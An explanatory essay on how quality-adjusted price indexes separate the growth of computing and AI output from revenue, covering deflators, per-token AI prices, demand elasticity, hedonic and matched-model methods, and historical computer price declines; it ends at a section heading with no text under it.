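# Falling quality-adjusted prices and what revenue misses about the spread of computing and AI

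## What a revenue figure leaves out

A quality-adjusted price is the price of a fixed amount of performance, rather than of a product that keeps changing. A sales figure combines how much buyers got with how much they paid for each unit, and economists use quality-adjusted prices to separate the two. The distinction matters little for bread or haircuts, which are much the same from year to year. But computers have improved and become cheaper together for decades, so spending on them has grown far more slowly than the amount of computing it bought. Artificial intelligence (AI) sold over the internet now follows the same pattern, on some measures far more steeply.

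### Price times quantity

Nominal revenue, the money that sellers receive at the prices of the day, equals price times quantity. BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), a handbook chapter from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives an example with fruit. Shoppers buy 10 apples at 20 cents in one year and 20 apples at 25 cents in the next. Their spending rises 150 percent, from $2 to $5, because the quantity doubles and the price rises 25 percent (2 × 1.25 = 2.5). The price of oranges doubles from 10 to 20 cents, and shoppers buy 20 instead of 30. Spending on oranges still rises by a third, from $3 to $4, even though the quantity falls by a third. A grocer who looked only at revenue would wrongly conclude that orange sales had grown in quantity.

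Turned around, the identity gives the quantity:

quantity growth factor = revenue growth factor ÷ price growth factor

Suppose that revenue grows by 10 percent in a year while the quality-adjusted price falls by 25 percent. Revenue is then 1.10 times its earlier value and the price is 0.75 times its earlier value, so quantity grows by a factor of 1.10 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.47. That is a 47 percent increase, more than the 35 percent found by adding the two percentages. If both rates hold for ten years, revenue ends up 2.6 times as large as it began, the price falls to under 6 percent of its starting level, and the quantity is about 46 times as large. Adding the two percentages each year would give a quantity only 20 times as large.

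The price index on the right-hand side is the deflator, and the division gives real quantity. BEA obtains most of its detailed quantity series this way because its source data are mostly in dollars, not units. The accuracy of the result therefore depends on the deflator. By BEA's standard, the index should closely match the revenue series in definition and coverage. For a fast-improving product, it must also hold quality constant. Landefeld and Grimm (2000), in *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*, compare computers to strawberries, which a price index tracks by weight rather than by the box. They argue that it should track computers at least by computing power. They estimate that the average price of a personal computer fell by about 7.7 percent a year from 1995 to 1999, while BEA's quality-adjusted index fell by 33.3 percent a year. If revenue were flat, the first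 rate would mean about 8 percent more machines each year and the second about 50 percent more computing.

Statisticians hold quality constant in two main ways. A matched-model index compares prices only for products on sale in both periods, and a hedonic index uses a regression of price on product characteristics.

### The units in which AI is sold

AI companies mostly sell inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Business customers usually pay for it by the token, a chunk of text. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Sellers quote a rate per million tokens. According to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), they meter the text a customer sends separately from the text the model returns, and some models also generate billable reasoning tokens before answering.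 Returned text typically costs about three times as much per token as text sent.

Counting tokens does not remove the need for deflators, because a token from a model that can find the bug in a program is a different product from a token from a model that cannot. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price buyers paid per token stayed fairly flat through 2025. Meanwhile, the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Buyers were moving to better models at about the same price per token, and a token count does not measure that improvement in quality.

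### Percent falls, "times cheaper" and log rates

Writers on falling prices use three different units, sometimes within a page of each other. If a price falls by a fraction *f* in a year, it becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times cheaper, and the log rate of decline is the natural logarithm of that number.

| Fall in a year | Times cheaper per year | Log rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 0.29 |
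| 40% | 1.67 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.30 |
| 92% | 13 | 2.56 |
| 99% | 100 | 4.61 |

At the top of the table, the percentage and the log rate are nearly equal, and a reader can ignore the difference. The gap widens further down because percentages bunch up as they approach 100. A 99 percent fall leaves the price at a tenth of what a 90 percent fall would leave. Log rates are also useful because they can be added. In the example above, revenue grows by 0.095 in logs and the price falls by 0.288, so quantity grows by 0.383, which converts back to the same factor of 1.47.

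Two recent AI figures show how much the choice of unit can hide. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, puts the fall in quality-adjusted prices per token at 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40 percent. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the fall in the cost of reaching a given test score at 13 times a year, or 92 percent. Forty against 92 sounds like a disagreement by a factor of two or so. But if someone deflated three years of flat revenue by each rate, the first would give a real quantity 4.6 times as large as at the start and the second one about 2,200 times as large. (The two studies measure different things, which accounts for a good part of the gap.)

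Converting a price decline from one period to another requires compounding. Roodman and Bye also express their trend as a fall of 47 percent per quarter. Multiplying that by four gives an annual fall of 188 percent, which is impossible. Each quarter leaves 53 percent of the previous price, and 0.53 to the fourth power is 0.079, so about 8 percent of the price remains after a year, which matches the 13-fold fall apart from rounding. Zhu cites an index from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that fell about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025. Over those 22 months, that is roughly 58 percent a year, or 2.4 times cheaper each year.

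### How buyers respond to a lower price

The identity holds whatever buyers do, so it can't predict how they will respond to a lower price. The price elasticity of demand measures that response as the percentage rise in quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. When the price falls, revenue rises if the elasticity is above one, stays the same if it is exactly one, and shrinks if it is below one.

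With a constant elasticity *e*, quantity changes in proportion to the price raised to the power −*e*, and revenue in proportion to the price raised to the power 1 − *e*. Here is what ten years of 25 percent price falls would do if nothing else changed:

| Elasticity | Quantity after ten years | Revenue after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 times the start | 0.24 times the start |
| 1 | 18 times the start | unchanged |
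| 1.5 | 75 times the start | 4.2 times the start |

In the first row, an industry's revenue falls by three-quarters while its output more than quadruples. Judged by revenue alone, the industry would appear to be in steep decline.

The table relies on an assumption that may not hold in real markets. A textbook chapter, *The Price Elasticity of Demand*, restricts the usual method of calculating an elasticity between two points to small changes in price, and a fall of nine-tenths is large. At a tenth of the old price, people may find uses that nobody had considered. Demand also shifts for reasons unrelated to price, as incomes rise or people learn what a product is good for. If the price cuts had caused all the growth in the earlier example, where revenue rose 10 percent and price fell 25 percent, the elasticity would be about 1.33. But some of that growth might have happened at constant prices,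 and revenue data alone cannot show how much.

There is little evidence on elasticity for AI. Demirer and colleagues used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can buy the same freely downloadable model from competing sellers. They compared those sellers and estimated elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11. These estimates include customers who switch to a cheaper seller without adding to total demand, so the elasticity for the whole market should be lower. They conclude that price cuts probably do not raise total spending in the short run. They leave open a larger response over several years, since firms take time to decide how to use the technology.

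*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports a much lower figure. Across models, a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. But this is a correlation between different products, and it understates how much buyers care about price because the more expensive models tend to be better. When Demirer and colleagues left out their controls for differences between models, their own estimate fell by half, to 0.55. Their within-model comparison deserves more weight. If it is roughly right, cheaper tokens alone do not explain a boom in AI revenue, and better models, new uses and new customers must explain most of it.

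### Four meanings of growth

When someone says that AI is growing fast, they may mean the money spent on it, the computation delivered, how widely it is used, or its value to users. These can grow at very different rates.

Revenue is the easiest thing to count, but even revenue estimates are incomplete. Those from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, cover only what outside customers pay for a company's own models. They omit any gain to Google from adding AI summaries to its search engine, and Microsoft's income from reselling OpenAI's models. Companies also record revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, OpenAI records only its own share of the sale, while Anthropic records the full amount, as You and Bye (2026) point out in *An update on AI's most important number*.

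Deflating revenue is meant to recover the amount of computation delivered, measured by what customers receive. If engineers find a way to produce the same answer with half the computing, real quantity is unchanged even though the chips do less work. Real quantity is therefore a poor guide to electricity use or chip sales. Revenue also leaves out free use of chatbots, and no deflator can recover it.

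Breadth of use, or diffusion, has a ceiling. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports, from a US Census Bureau survey, that 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share was 32 percent. Among the adopters, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer. The share of firms using AI can rise to at most about five and a half times that 18 percent, but the number of tokens a single firm can use has no obvious upper limit. A hundredfold rise in real quantity could therefore come largely from firms that already had AI.

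Value to users is the hardest of the four to measure. Aubakirova and colleagues remark that code that saves a developer an hour is worth far more than the few dollars of AI use that produced it, and none of that surplus appears in anyone's revenue. But value does not necessarily grow as fast as real quantity. Suppose a price drops from a dollar to ten cents and a customer starts buying only then. The purchase must be worth at least ten cents to that customer but less than a dollar, or it would have happened earlier. Valuing all the new volume at a dollar therefore overstates the gain, and valuing it at ten cents understates it. BEA similarly warns that inflation-adjusted dollar totals for computers overstate their relative importance to economic growth. Zhu also states that a price index for AI does not measure the welfare that buyers gained.

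### Why people watch AI revenue

Some forecasters hope that revenue will show how close the world is to transformative AI. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's 2016 post *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on AI's effect on the world rather than its test scores, which is partly why an economic measure appeals. Muehlhauser later complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The definition sets a very high standard, which a merely large and profitable industry would not meet.

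The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, according to You and Bye. It had already tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. If revenue kept tripling every year, they calculate, frontier AI would match the current size of the world economy in about six years. They call this calculation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. They argue that within those six years, either the growth will slow or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy. Revenue also pays for the computers that companies use to build their next models, so it contributes to progress as well as reflecting it.

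According to You and Bye, how to read the trend depends on whether the money comes from better models or from the spread of existing ones. This spread slows after a few years as a market fills up, while improvements in models can keep opening new markets for as long as they continue. A revenue total does not separate the two. If models stopped improving tomorrow, You and Bye expect that revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while as more customers adopted existing products.

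## How to build a price index that holds quality constant

An estimate of real quantity is only as accurate as its deflator, and statisticians can build quite different deflators from the same price lists. In *Econometric Estimates of Prices Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*, Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport (1993) used 1,883 list prices of personal computers on sale in the United States between 1989 and 1992. The average price fell by about 11 percent a year. Among models that stayed on sale unchanged from one year to the next, prices fell by about 20 percent a year. Regressions that held quality constant gave an annual decline of about 30 percent.

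### Choosing the product, the characteristics and the prices

The first step is to define the product so that it includes only items buyers treat as versions of the same thing. Berndt and colleagues excluded toy computers and file servers by setting limits on memory, speed and disk size. Even within those limits, they found separate markets for desktops and portables. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 32 percent a year for desktops and 24 percent for portables, and buyers in the two markets paid different amounts for the same feature.

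Next come the characteristics, which should be things that buyers pay for and that someone has recorded consistently. Berndt and Griliches (1993), in *Price Indexes for Microcomputers*, used memory, clock speed, disk storage, the number of floppy drives and expansion slots, the type of processor and the manufacturer's name. Such lists are always a compromise. Clock speed is easy to find in an advertisement, but Holdway, in *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, warns that one processor can significantly outperform another running at the same speed. (For AI models, researchers use scores on benchmark tests instead.)

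The next step is collecting prices, which often exhausts the budget. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), where Holdway was an economist, compiles the Producer Price Index from prices that American producers report each month. At the end of the 1990s, 30 computer makers reported on 121 products, including 37 desktops. A regression for desktops may need 20 or more characteristics, so 37 machines were far too few, and BLS gathered several hundred more prices and specifications from manufacturers' websites. An analyst needed about two weeks to enter and check the data and another two to run the regressions, and BLS could update its desktop data only once a quarter.

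### Matched models

The simplest method is the matched-model index. For each product on sale in both periods, the statistician divides the new price by the old one, then averages these ratios. Because each product is compared with itself, all its features stay constant, including any that nobody recorded, so the statistician doesn't have to measure quality.

Matching models across years is difficult because few stay on sale unchanged for long. Berndt and colleagues could match 18 models between 1989 and 1990, but only 14 between 1991 and 1992, which was 3 percent of the models on sale in 1991. According to Holdway, a desktop in the BLS sample lasted about three months on average before some part of it changed.

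Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, argues that the missing products do more than shrink the sample, because they tend to be the ones whose market value has fallen most. Products tend to leave the market when something better has made them obsolete, so a matched-model index drops them just when their prices would have pulled the average down. About 85 percent of personal computers disappeared each year in the market Pakes studied. His matched-model indexes for 1995 to 1999 showed price changes close to zero, while his hedonic index fell by 15 to 19 percent a year.

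New products cause a related problem. When a replacement enters the sample, statisticians often link it in, which means they assume that its quality-adjusted price moved in line with those of the products already there. The index therefore misses any extra value for money the replacement offers. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives an example from Intel's price lists. Intel sold its i3-2100 processor for $120 from early 2011 until early 2013, then replaced it with the i3-3210, which was a little faster, used less power and cost $117. The price of the old chip never changed, so a strict matched-model index would record no change.

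The method works when sellers cut the prices of old products as soon as better ones appear, because the price cut then reflects the improvement. Intel used to do this, and the official microprocessor price index nearly stopped falling after it ended the practice. Zhu finds that new AI models also tend to enter at prices close to those of the models they surpass. A flat index is a warning sign when the products on sale keep getting better.

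### Direct quality adjustment

A statistician who knows what an improvement is worth can subtract it from the new price:

adjusted price ratio = (new price − value of the improvement) ÷ old price

Sometimes the producer can supply the value of a quality change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)* (2011) gives the invented example of a steel nail that sells for $1.25 until its maker starts to galvanize it against rust and raises the price to $2.00, a 60 percent increase before adjusting for quality. The maker reports that galvanizing adds 50 cents to the cost of each nail. Subtracting that from the new price leaves a comparable price of $1.50, so the quality-adjusted increase is 20 percent.

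Computer makers often can't give such a figure, and BLS then estimates it with a regression. In Holdway's example, a desktop costs $1,500 in both periods, but its memory doubles from 32 to 64 megabytes. A regression on 685 desktops from June 1999 put the price of memory at $1.686 per megabyte, with other features held constant, so the extra 32 megabytes are worth $53.95. Subtracting that from the second period's $1,500 leaves $1,446.05, a 3.6 percent fall in the adjusted price.

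BLS uses the regression only to value an upgrade. The prices in the index still come from the producers in its sample, and the price of a machine that hasn't changed needs no adjustment.

### Hedonic regression: period effects or filled-in prices

A hedonic index uses the regression more heavily, to compare whole sets of products that may have no model in common. There are two main versions. The time-dummy method pools the prices from both periods and fits one equation:

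log price = constant + coefficients × characteristics + period effect

The period effect is zero for every product in the first period and a single estimated value, δ, for every product in the second. It is the price difference between the periods that the characteristics don't explain. Raising *e* to the power δ turns it into a price ratio. If δ is −0.30, the ratio is 0.74, and the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 26 percent. With more periods, each has its own effect measured against the first, and converting each effect to a ratio gives the index.

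A regression on logs predicts the average log price, and converting that average back into dollars gives less than the average price. The error cancels only if prices scatter equally widely around the fitted line in both periods. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began adding a correction to its microprocessor indexes with the data for January 2024, according to its *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors*.

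Hedonic imputation fits a separate equation to each period and uses it to estimate missing prices. The first period's equation estimates what a new product would have cost before it existed, and the second period's equation estimates what a discontinued product would cost now. Every product then has two prices, and the statistician averages the price ratios as in a matched-model index. When the regression estimates are imprecise, Pakes recommends keeping the observed prices of products that survive and imputing only the prices of those that do not.

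The time-dummy method forces a megabyte of memory to add the same percentage to the price in both periods, as Silver and Heravi (2006) explain in *The Difference Between Hedonic Imputation Indexes and Time Dummy Hedonic Indexes*. On a graph of log price against memory, the two periods are then parallel lines, so the gap between them is the same everywhere. Imputation lets the lines have different slopes, so the price change depends on the amount of memory at which one measures it, and therefore on which computers' characteristics one holds constant.

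### An example by hand

Take an invented market with three computers that differ only in speed.

| Computer | Speed | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| B | 200 | $1,600 | Discontinued |
| C | 400 | Not yet on sale | $1,600 |

Only model A is on sale in both years, and its price stays the same, so the matched-model index shows no change. The average price is also $1,300 in both years. But a buyer with $1,600 can now get a machine twice as fast.

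We can impute C's price in year 1 from what speed cost then. B was twice as fast as A and cost 1.6 times as much. If the next doubling also multiplied the price by 1.6, C would have cost $1,600 × 1.6 = $2,560. It sells for $1,600 in year 2, which is 0.625 times that. A's price is the same in both years, so its ratio is 1. The geometric mean of the two ratios is the square root of 1 × 0.625, or 0.79, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 21 percent.

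The $2,560 estimate depends on the assumed shape of the relation between price and speed, because nobody sold a machine as fast as C in year 1. A straight line through A and B gives a price of $6 per unit of speed and a year-1 price of $2,800 for C, so the index falls by 24 percent.

An equally reasonable method starts from the machines on sale in year 1 and estimates what B would cost in year 2. In year 2, four times A's speed costs 1.6 times as much, so twice its speed should cost about 1.26 times as much (the square root of 1.6), or $1,265. B's price ratio is then 0.79, and the geometric mean for A and B is 0.89, a fall of 11 percent. A time-dummy regression on all four prices, using the log of speed, gives a period effect of −0.141, or a fall of 13 percent.

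| Method | Change in price |
|---|---|
| Matched model (A only) | 0% |
| Imputation, year-1 machines (A and B) | −11% |
| Time dummy | −13% |
| Imputation, both sets combined | −16% |
| Imputation, year-2 machines (A and C) | −21% |

The hedonic figures are all arithmetically correct. They differ because speed became cheaper mainly at the top of the range, so an index that includes C falls further than one that includes B. The figures are usually closer together when there are hundreds of products and a shorter gap between periods.

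Direct adjustment works poorly for a quality change this large because the result depends on which price is adjusted. At $6 a unit, C's extra 200 units of speed over B are worth $1,200. Subtracting that from C's price leaves $400, which is 75 percent below B's $1,600. Adding it to B's price instead gives $2,800, and C's $1,600 is 43 percent below that. For Holdway's memory upgrade, adjusting the old price instead of the new one changes the result only from 3.6 to 3.5 percent.

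### Weights and chaining

So far each machine has counted equally, so one that hardly anyone bought affects the index as much as the best seller. If C took 90 percent of sales in year 2 and A the rest, weighting their ratios by those shares would give a fall of 35 percent instead of 21 percent. If C took only 10 percent, the fall would be 5 percent.

A Laspeyres index weights products by what people bought in the first period, and a Paasche index uses what they bought in the second. Many economists prefer a formula that treats both periods alike, such as the Törnqvist index, a geometric mean weighted by average shares of spending. Silver and Heravi extend it to products that appear in only one period by giving them half of their share in that period. If surviving models take 60 percent of spending in the first period and 70 percent in the second, they get a combined weight of 65 percent,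 while discontinued models get 20 percent and new ones get 15 percent. With equal spending on each machine on sale, this formula gives the 16 percent fall in the table above. A time-dummy regression can use the same weights, so that better-selling products count for more when the line is fitted.

Sales figures by model are hard to get. Pakes had figures only for broad groups defined by company, brand, chip and speed, so he divided each group's sales equally among its machines. BLS builds rough weights into its sampling by giving larger firms and better-selling products a higher chance of selection. When nobody has sales data, recalculating the index under different plausible weights is a useful check. The missing data matter if the result changes as much as it does for A and C.

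The last step is to chain the periods together by comparing each period with the one before and multiplying the results. Chaining suits products that change quickly because neighbouring periods have more models in common, and more similar characteristics, than distant ones. The same reasoning applies to time-dummy regressions. Pooling many years gives the largest sample, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that computers' characteristics change too much over a long span, and that a series of regressions on adjacent periods may reduce the problem.

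Chaining has its own weakness, called drift. Suppose two products each cost $1 and each take half of spending. One goes on sale at 50 cents, and shoppers stock up until it takes 90 percent of spending. When its price returns to $1, they use up their stocks, and its share drops to 10 percent. A chained Törnqvist index falls from 1 to 0.62 during the sale but recovers only to 0.87. It shows a permanent fall of 13 percent even though both prices are back where they started. Comparing the last period directly with the first reveals the error, because that comparison shows no price change.

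### Where hedonic indexes go wrong

A regression holds constant only the characteristics included in it. If an omitted feature improves over time, part of what buyers pay for the improvement looks like a price increase, and the index falls too slowly. If the omitted feature gets worse, as when a manufacturer cuts back on customer support, the index falls too fast. Economists disagree about which error is more common. In *Reassessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices*, Benkard and Bajari argue that unobserved characteristics can bias a standard hedonic index upward.

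A large brand effect in the regression can indicate that the list of features omits something that affects price. In Holdway's regression, machines from one company cost $257 more than others with the same listed features. He suggests that name recognition, customer loyalty or warranty terms may explain the difference. Similarly, Berndt and colleagues reason that if a model's launch year still helps to predict price after the regression has accounted for the listed features, successive generations probably differ in some way that the list leaves out. A good overall fit does not rule out such omissions, since Holdway's equation explained 96 percent of the variation in price and still had the $257 gap.

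New products make quality-adjusted prices harder to interpret. In Adams and Sawyer's data for late 2017, newly introduced Intel processors sold for about 27 percent less than continuing ones with the same measured characteristics. The regression alone can't show whether the new chips brought a real price cut or lacked something unmeasured that buyers valued.

Coefficients can also jump from one period to the next. When Pakes fitted a separate equation for each year, the coefficients on processor speed changed sign, and his tests rejected nearly every version of the hypothesis that the coefficients were constant. They changed most in the year that Intel's Pentium II chip spread through the market. Yet his hedonic indexes barely changed when he altered the list of characteristics or the form of the equation. Expensive computers tend to be better in every way, so it is hard to separate the effects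 of speed and memory on price, but a regression can still predict the price of the whole machine quite well.

How much the instability matters therefore depends on the method. Imputation uses the predicted price of a whole machine, so it can work even when individual coefficients are odd. Direct adjustment uses one coefficient at a time, so an odd or outdated value goes straight into the index. The BLS figure for desktop memory was $1.686 per megabyte in 1999. In the agency's 2011 example it was $25.77 per gigabyte, about 1.5 percent as much for the same amount of memory.

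Another weakness of the time-dummy method is that it assumes the coefficients stay constant. Pakes and others advise using imputation when they change. But imputation's separate equations need more data, and Adams and Sawyer found that this can outweigh the advantage. They simulated a chip market in which continuing products never changed price, drew many small samples and compared the index from each sample with the index for the full market. In their main test, the simple time-dummy index had a typical error of 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points, against 1.4 to 1.6 for the more flexible hedonic methods. It was still more accurate when the full-market index was calculated with a more flexible method. When that index was calculated with a version that has separate effects for new and discontinued chips, that version became more accurate than the simple one only in samples of more than about 500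 observations. All the methods had large errors relative to the quarterly price fall being measured, which was only about 2 percent.

Finally, the prices may be wrong. Most studies of computers use list prices, and Berndt and colleagues note that earlier "street" prices were frequently 35 percent lower. A constant discount doesn't affect the index, because it cancels out of the ratio between two years' prices. A changing discount distorts the trend, in a direction that is hard to guess. Berndt and Griliches report results from two of their students, Cohen and Kim, who began with largely the same records for 1982 to 1987. After adjusting for general inflation, Cohen found that list prices fell 28 percent a year and discount prices 30 percent, while Kim found declines of 28 and 24 percent. Zhu's index for AI also uses list prices, and would understate the fall if large customers' discounts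 grew over the period. Detecting the problem requires comparing list prices with actual invoices or with independent sellers' prices.

### What the index measures in theory

The economist Sherwin Rosen gave hedonic regression its standard interpretation in 1974. In his model of a competitive market, buyers care about a product's characteristics, such as a computer's speed, and better characteristics cost sellers more to provide. Trade between them produces a schedule that links characteristics to price. Each buyer picks the point on the schedule where a little more speed costs what it is worth to them. A regression estimates the schedule, and a hedonic index tracks how it moves over time. The schedule doesn't show how much any one buyer would pay for a much faster machine, because different buyers choose different points on it.

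Pakes adds that sellers of new technology usually have some market power, so the price combines the cost of production with a markup that depends on which competing products are on sale. A new chip can immediately reduce the markup on the previous leader, and the coefficients will shift even though neither costs nor tastes have changed. He therefore gives the individual coefficients no economic meaning, and doesn't expect them to be stable or even to have the sign that common sense suggests.

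He shows that the index can still put a bound on the change in the cost of living. In the example above, someone bought B for $1,600. On the year-2 schedule, a machine of B's speed would cost $1,265. With $335 less, this person could still buy a machine like B and everything else they bought before. They may do better by choosing A or C instead, so they are at least as well off as they were. Their cost of living has therefore fallen by at least $335. In general, a hedonic index based on first-period purchases is an upper bound on the change in the cost of living, so living costs fell at least as much as the index did.

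The argument holds only if the old product, or something close to it, is on sale in the second period, and B is not. For features that everyone wants more of, such as speed, Pakes suggests a cautious fix, which is to replace B's estimated price with the price of an available machine that is at least as good. Here that is C, at $1,600, so the guaranteed saving is zero. In a market with hundreds of machines, the next one up would cost only slightly more than B's estimated price. The harder case is a discontinued product that some people still prefer and that nothing else resembles. Pakes's example is the Model T Ford, which antique car enthusiasts might gladly buy at its old price, but there are too few of them to make it worth producing. As a check, he dropped every discontinued computer whose features lay outside the range still on sale, and his indexes hardly changed.

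The bound may be far from the true value. Suppose someone would have paid $4,000 for a machine like C in year 1. When C arrives at $1,600, that person gains $2,400, but the index counts only the $960 drop from the imputed price of $2,560. The index also omits the benefit of a wider choice of machines at a given level of quality. Laptops brought large gains to people who valued portability at more than the extra cost, and neither a hedonic nor a matched-model index includes those gains. Measuring them requires a model of what households want, and Pakes judged that estimating one took too many assumptions for an official price index.

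## How fast computer and chip prices fell

Economists who studied one kind of computer at a time mostly found that its quality-adjusted price fell by 20 to 30 percent a year. In 2000, Landefeld and Grimm listed a dozen such studies, with rates from 14 to 40 percent. But 20 to 30 percent is a poor guide to computing as a whole, because the official American index for all computers has fallen much more slowly over the past half-century, and estimates for microprocessors in the early 2010s range from under 4 percent to 42 percent a year.

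### Mainframes and personal computers

The first studies of quality-adjusted computer prices covered mainframes, the large machines that made up nearly the whole market until 1965. Landefeld and Grimm list several estimates of how fast mainframe prices fell. Gregory Chow's estimate is 21 percent a year from 1960 to 1965, and that of Jack Triplett, who surveyed the early research, is 27 percent a year from 1953 to 1972. For 1972 to 1984, Cole and colleagues estimated 19 percent a year and Cartwright estimated 14 percent. Cartwright's estimate probably includes disk drives, printers and other equipment attached to the computer.

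Gordon (1990), in *Computer Processors and Peripherals*, covered the longest period, from 1951 to 1984. He combined a published compilation of early machines with listings from the magazine *Computerworld*, and included minicomputers from 1965. His quality-adjusted price index fell from 133,666 to 100 over the period, though the 1951 figure depends on a single machine, the UNIVAC I, which the Census Bureau received that year. Without adjusting for quality, the average price paid for a mainframe more than doubled over roughly the same decades, from $420,000 in 1955 to $968,000 in 1984.

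Gordon's two computer price indexes both fell by about 20 percent a year, but their published rates are in different units. The 1990 chapter gives a log rate of 21.8 percent, while *The Postwar Evolution of Computer Prices* (Gordon 1987) gives an ordinary compound rate of 19.8 percent. The 1987 index started higher, at 147,692, and fell further over the same 33 years, so its rate would be the larger of the two if both were in the same units. In compound terms, the 1990 index fell by 19.6 percent a year. The 22 percent that Landefeld and Grimm list for Gordon is also a log rate. If the lone 1951 machine is left out, the compound rate from 1954 is 17.6 percent.

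Personal computer prices fell faster. Berndt and Griliches estimated that they fell by about 28 percent a year from 1982 to 1988, after subtracting general inflation. Consumer prices were rising by about 3.5 percent a year, so the fall in dollars was nearer 25 percent. For 1989 to 1992, Berndt and colleagues found the average annual declines described above, 32 percent for desktops and 24 percent for portables. The rate varied widely from year to year. Among models that stayed on sale unchanged, prices fell by less than 1 percent in 1991 and by 43 percent in 1992.

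Some of the 1992 drop may not have been a price cut, because the data for 1989 to 1992 are list prices, and in 1992 the big brands lowered theirs to match what other sellers were already charging. Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport (2000) point out in *Price and Quality of Desktop and Mobile Personal Computers* that this could overstate the fall in that period. They assembled 9,042 observations from 1976, when personal computers first went on sale, to 1999. Over those 23 years the quality-adjusted price of a desktop fell by a factor of about 1,600, or 27 percent a year. The fall was faster in the 1990s than before, and fastest at the end of the decade. In a related study, also in Landefeld and Grimm's list, Berndt and Rappaport estimate annual falls of 18 percent until 1989, 32 percent from 1989 to 1994 and 39 percent from 1994 to 1999.

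| Product | Years | Fall per year | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes and minicomputers | 1951–84 | 20% | Gordon |
| Mainframes | 1953–72 | 27% | Triplett |
| Mainframes | 1960–65 | 21% | Chow |
| Mainframes | 1972–84 | 14% and 19% | Cartwright; Cole and colleagues |
| Personal computers | 1982–88 | 28% (real) | Berndt and Griliches |
| Desktops | 1989–92 | 32% | Berndt and colleagues |
| Portables | 1989–92 | 24% | Berndt and colleagues |
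| Desktops | 1976–99 | 27% | Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport |
| Personal computers | 1994–99 | 39% | Berndt and Rappaport |

### BEA adopts a hedonic index

For more than two decades, the official accounts ignored the fall in computer prices. BLS had no producer price index for computers, so BEA assumed that their price never changed. The accounts therefore showed the real quantity of computers growing exactly as fast as spending on them. According to Landefeld and Grimm, who both worked at BEA, skepticism about this assumption grew as computers became cheaper and more capable.

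BEA worked with IBM, then the leading maker of mainframes, on hedonic regressions for computers and related equipment. BEA introduced the resulting index in December 1985, covering the years from 1969, and later extended it back to 1959. The index raised measured growth in real gross national product between 1982 and 1988 from 3.8 to 4.1 percent a year.

Gordon agreed with the principle but thought BEA had applied it too narrowly. The new index left out minicomputers and personal computers, even though mainframes had fallen from 97 percent of American spending on computers in 1969 to 46 percent in 1984. The accounts also still assumed that computer prices were constant before 1969.

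His main complaint was about how BEA combined computers with other office machines. BEA measured real quantities at the prices of 1982, when computers were already cheap. From 1969 to 1982 its computer index fell by 13.1 percent a year, but its deflator for all office, computing and accounting machinery fell by only 3.5 percent. From 1957 to 1971 the computer part of the deflator fell by 29 percent and the rest rose by 8 percent, yet the combined deflator rose by 157 percent.

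An invented example shows how that can happen. Set every price index at 100 in 1982. In 1957 the only office machines on sale are typewriters, with an index of 40, which rises to 43 by 1971. Computers are also on sale by then, with an index of 500 because their price will fall by four-fifths by 1982. Of every $100 spent on office machines in 1971, $50 goes to typewriters and $50 to computers. At 1982 prices, the typewriters count as $116 and the computers as only $10. The combined deflator is therefore 100 ÷ 126, or 79 on the index scale. It has nearly doubled from 40 in 1957, even though typewriter prices rose only slightly and computer prices were falling.

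Gordon recommended chaining, and BEA switched to chained indexes in 1995. According to Landefeld and Grimm, the change lowered measured growth in real gross domestic product (GDP) from 1991 to 1995 by half a percentage point a year, and falling computer prices accounted for about three-fifths of the reduction. The better weights removed some of the measured growth that the hedonic index had added.

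Other economists were uneasy about the index itself. In *Panel Discussion*, with Hulten and colleagues, Denison began by noting that the index behaved very differently from prices in general. When one industry's deflator falls steeply while most others rise, that industry can account for a large part of the economy's measured growth, so any error in the deflator can distort measured growth for the whole economy.

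By the late 1990s, some people suspected that the American boom was an artifact of hedonic methods. Landefeld and Grimm responded by comparing hedonic results with a matched-model index that Aizcorbe, Corrado and Doms had built from quarterly prices and sales of personal computers, without using regression. From the end of 1994 to the end of 1998, the matched-model index fell by 30.6 percent a year for desktops and 24.6 percent for notebooks, while their hedonic index fell by 31.0 and 26.3 percent.

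That is good evidence that the price declines were not an artifact of the regressions, though it applies only while sellers keep cutting the prices of old machines.

### The official record since 1978

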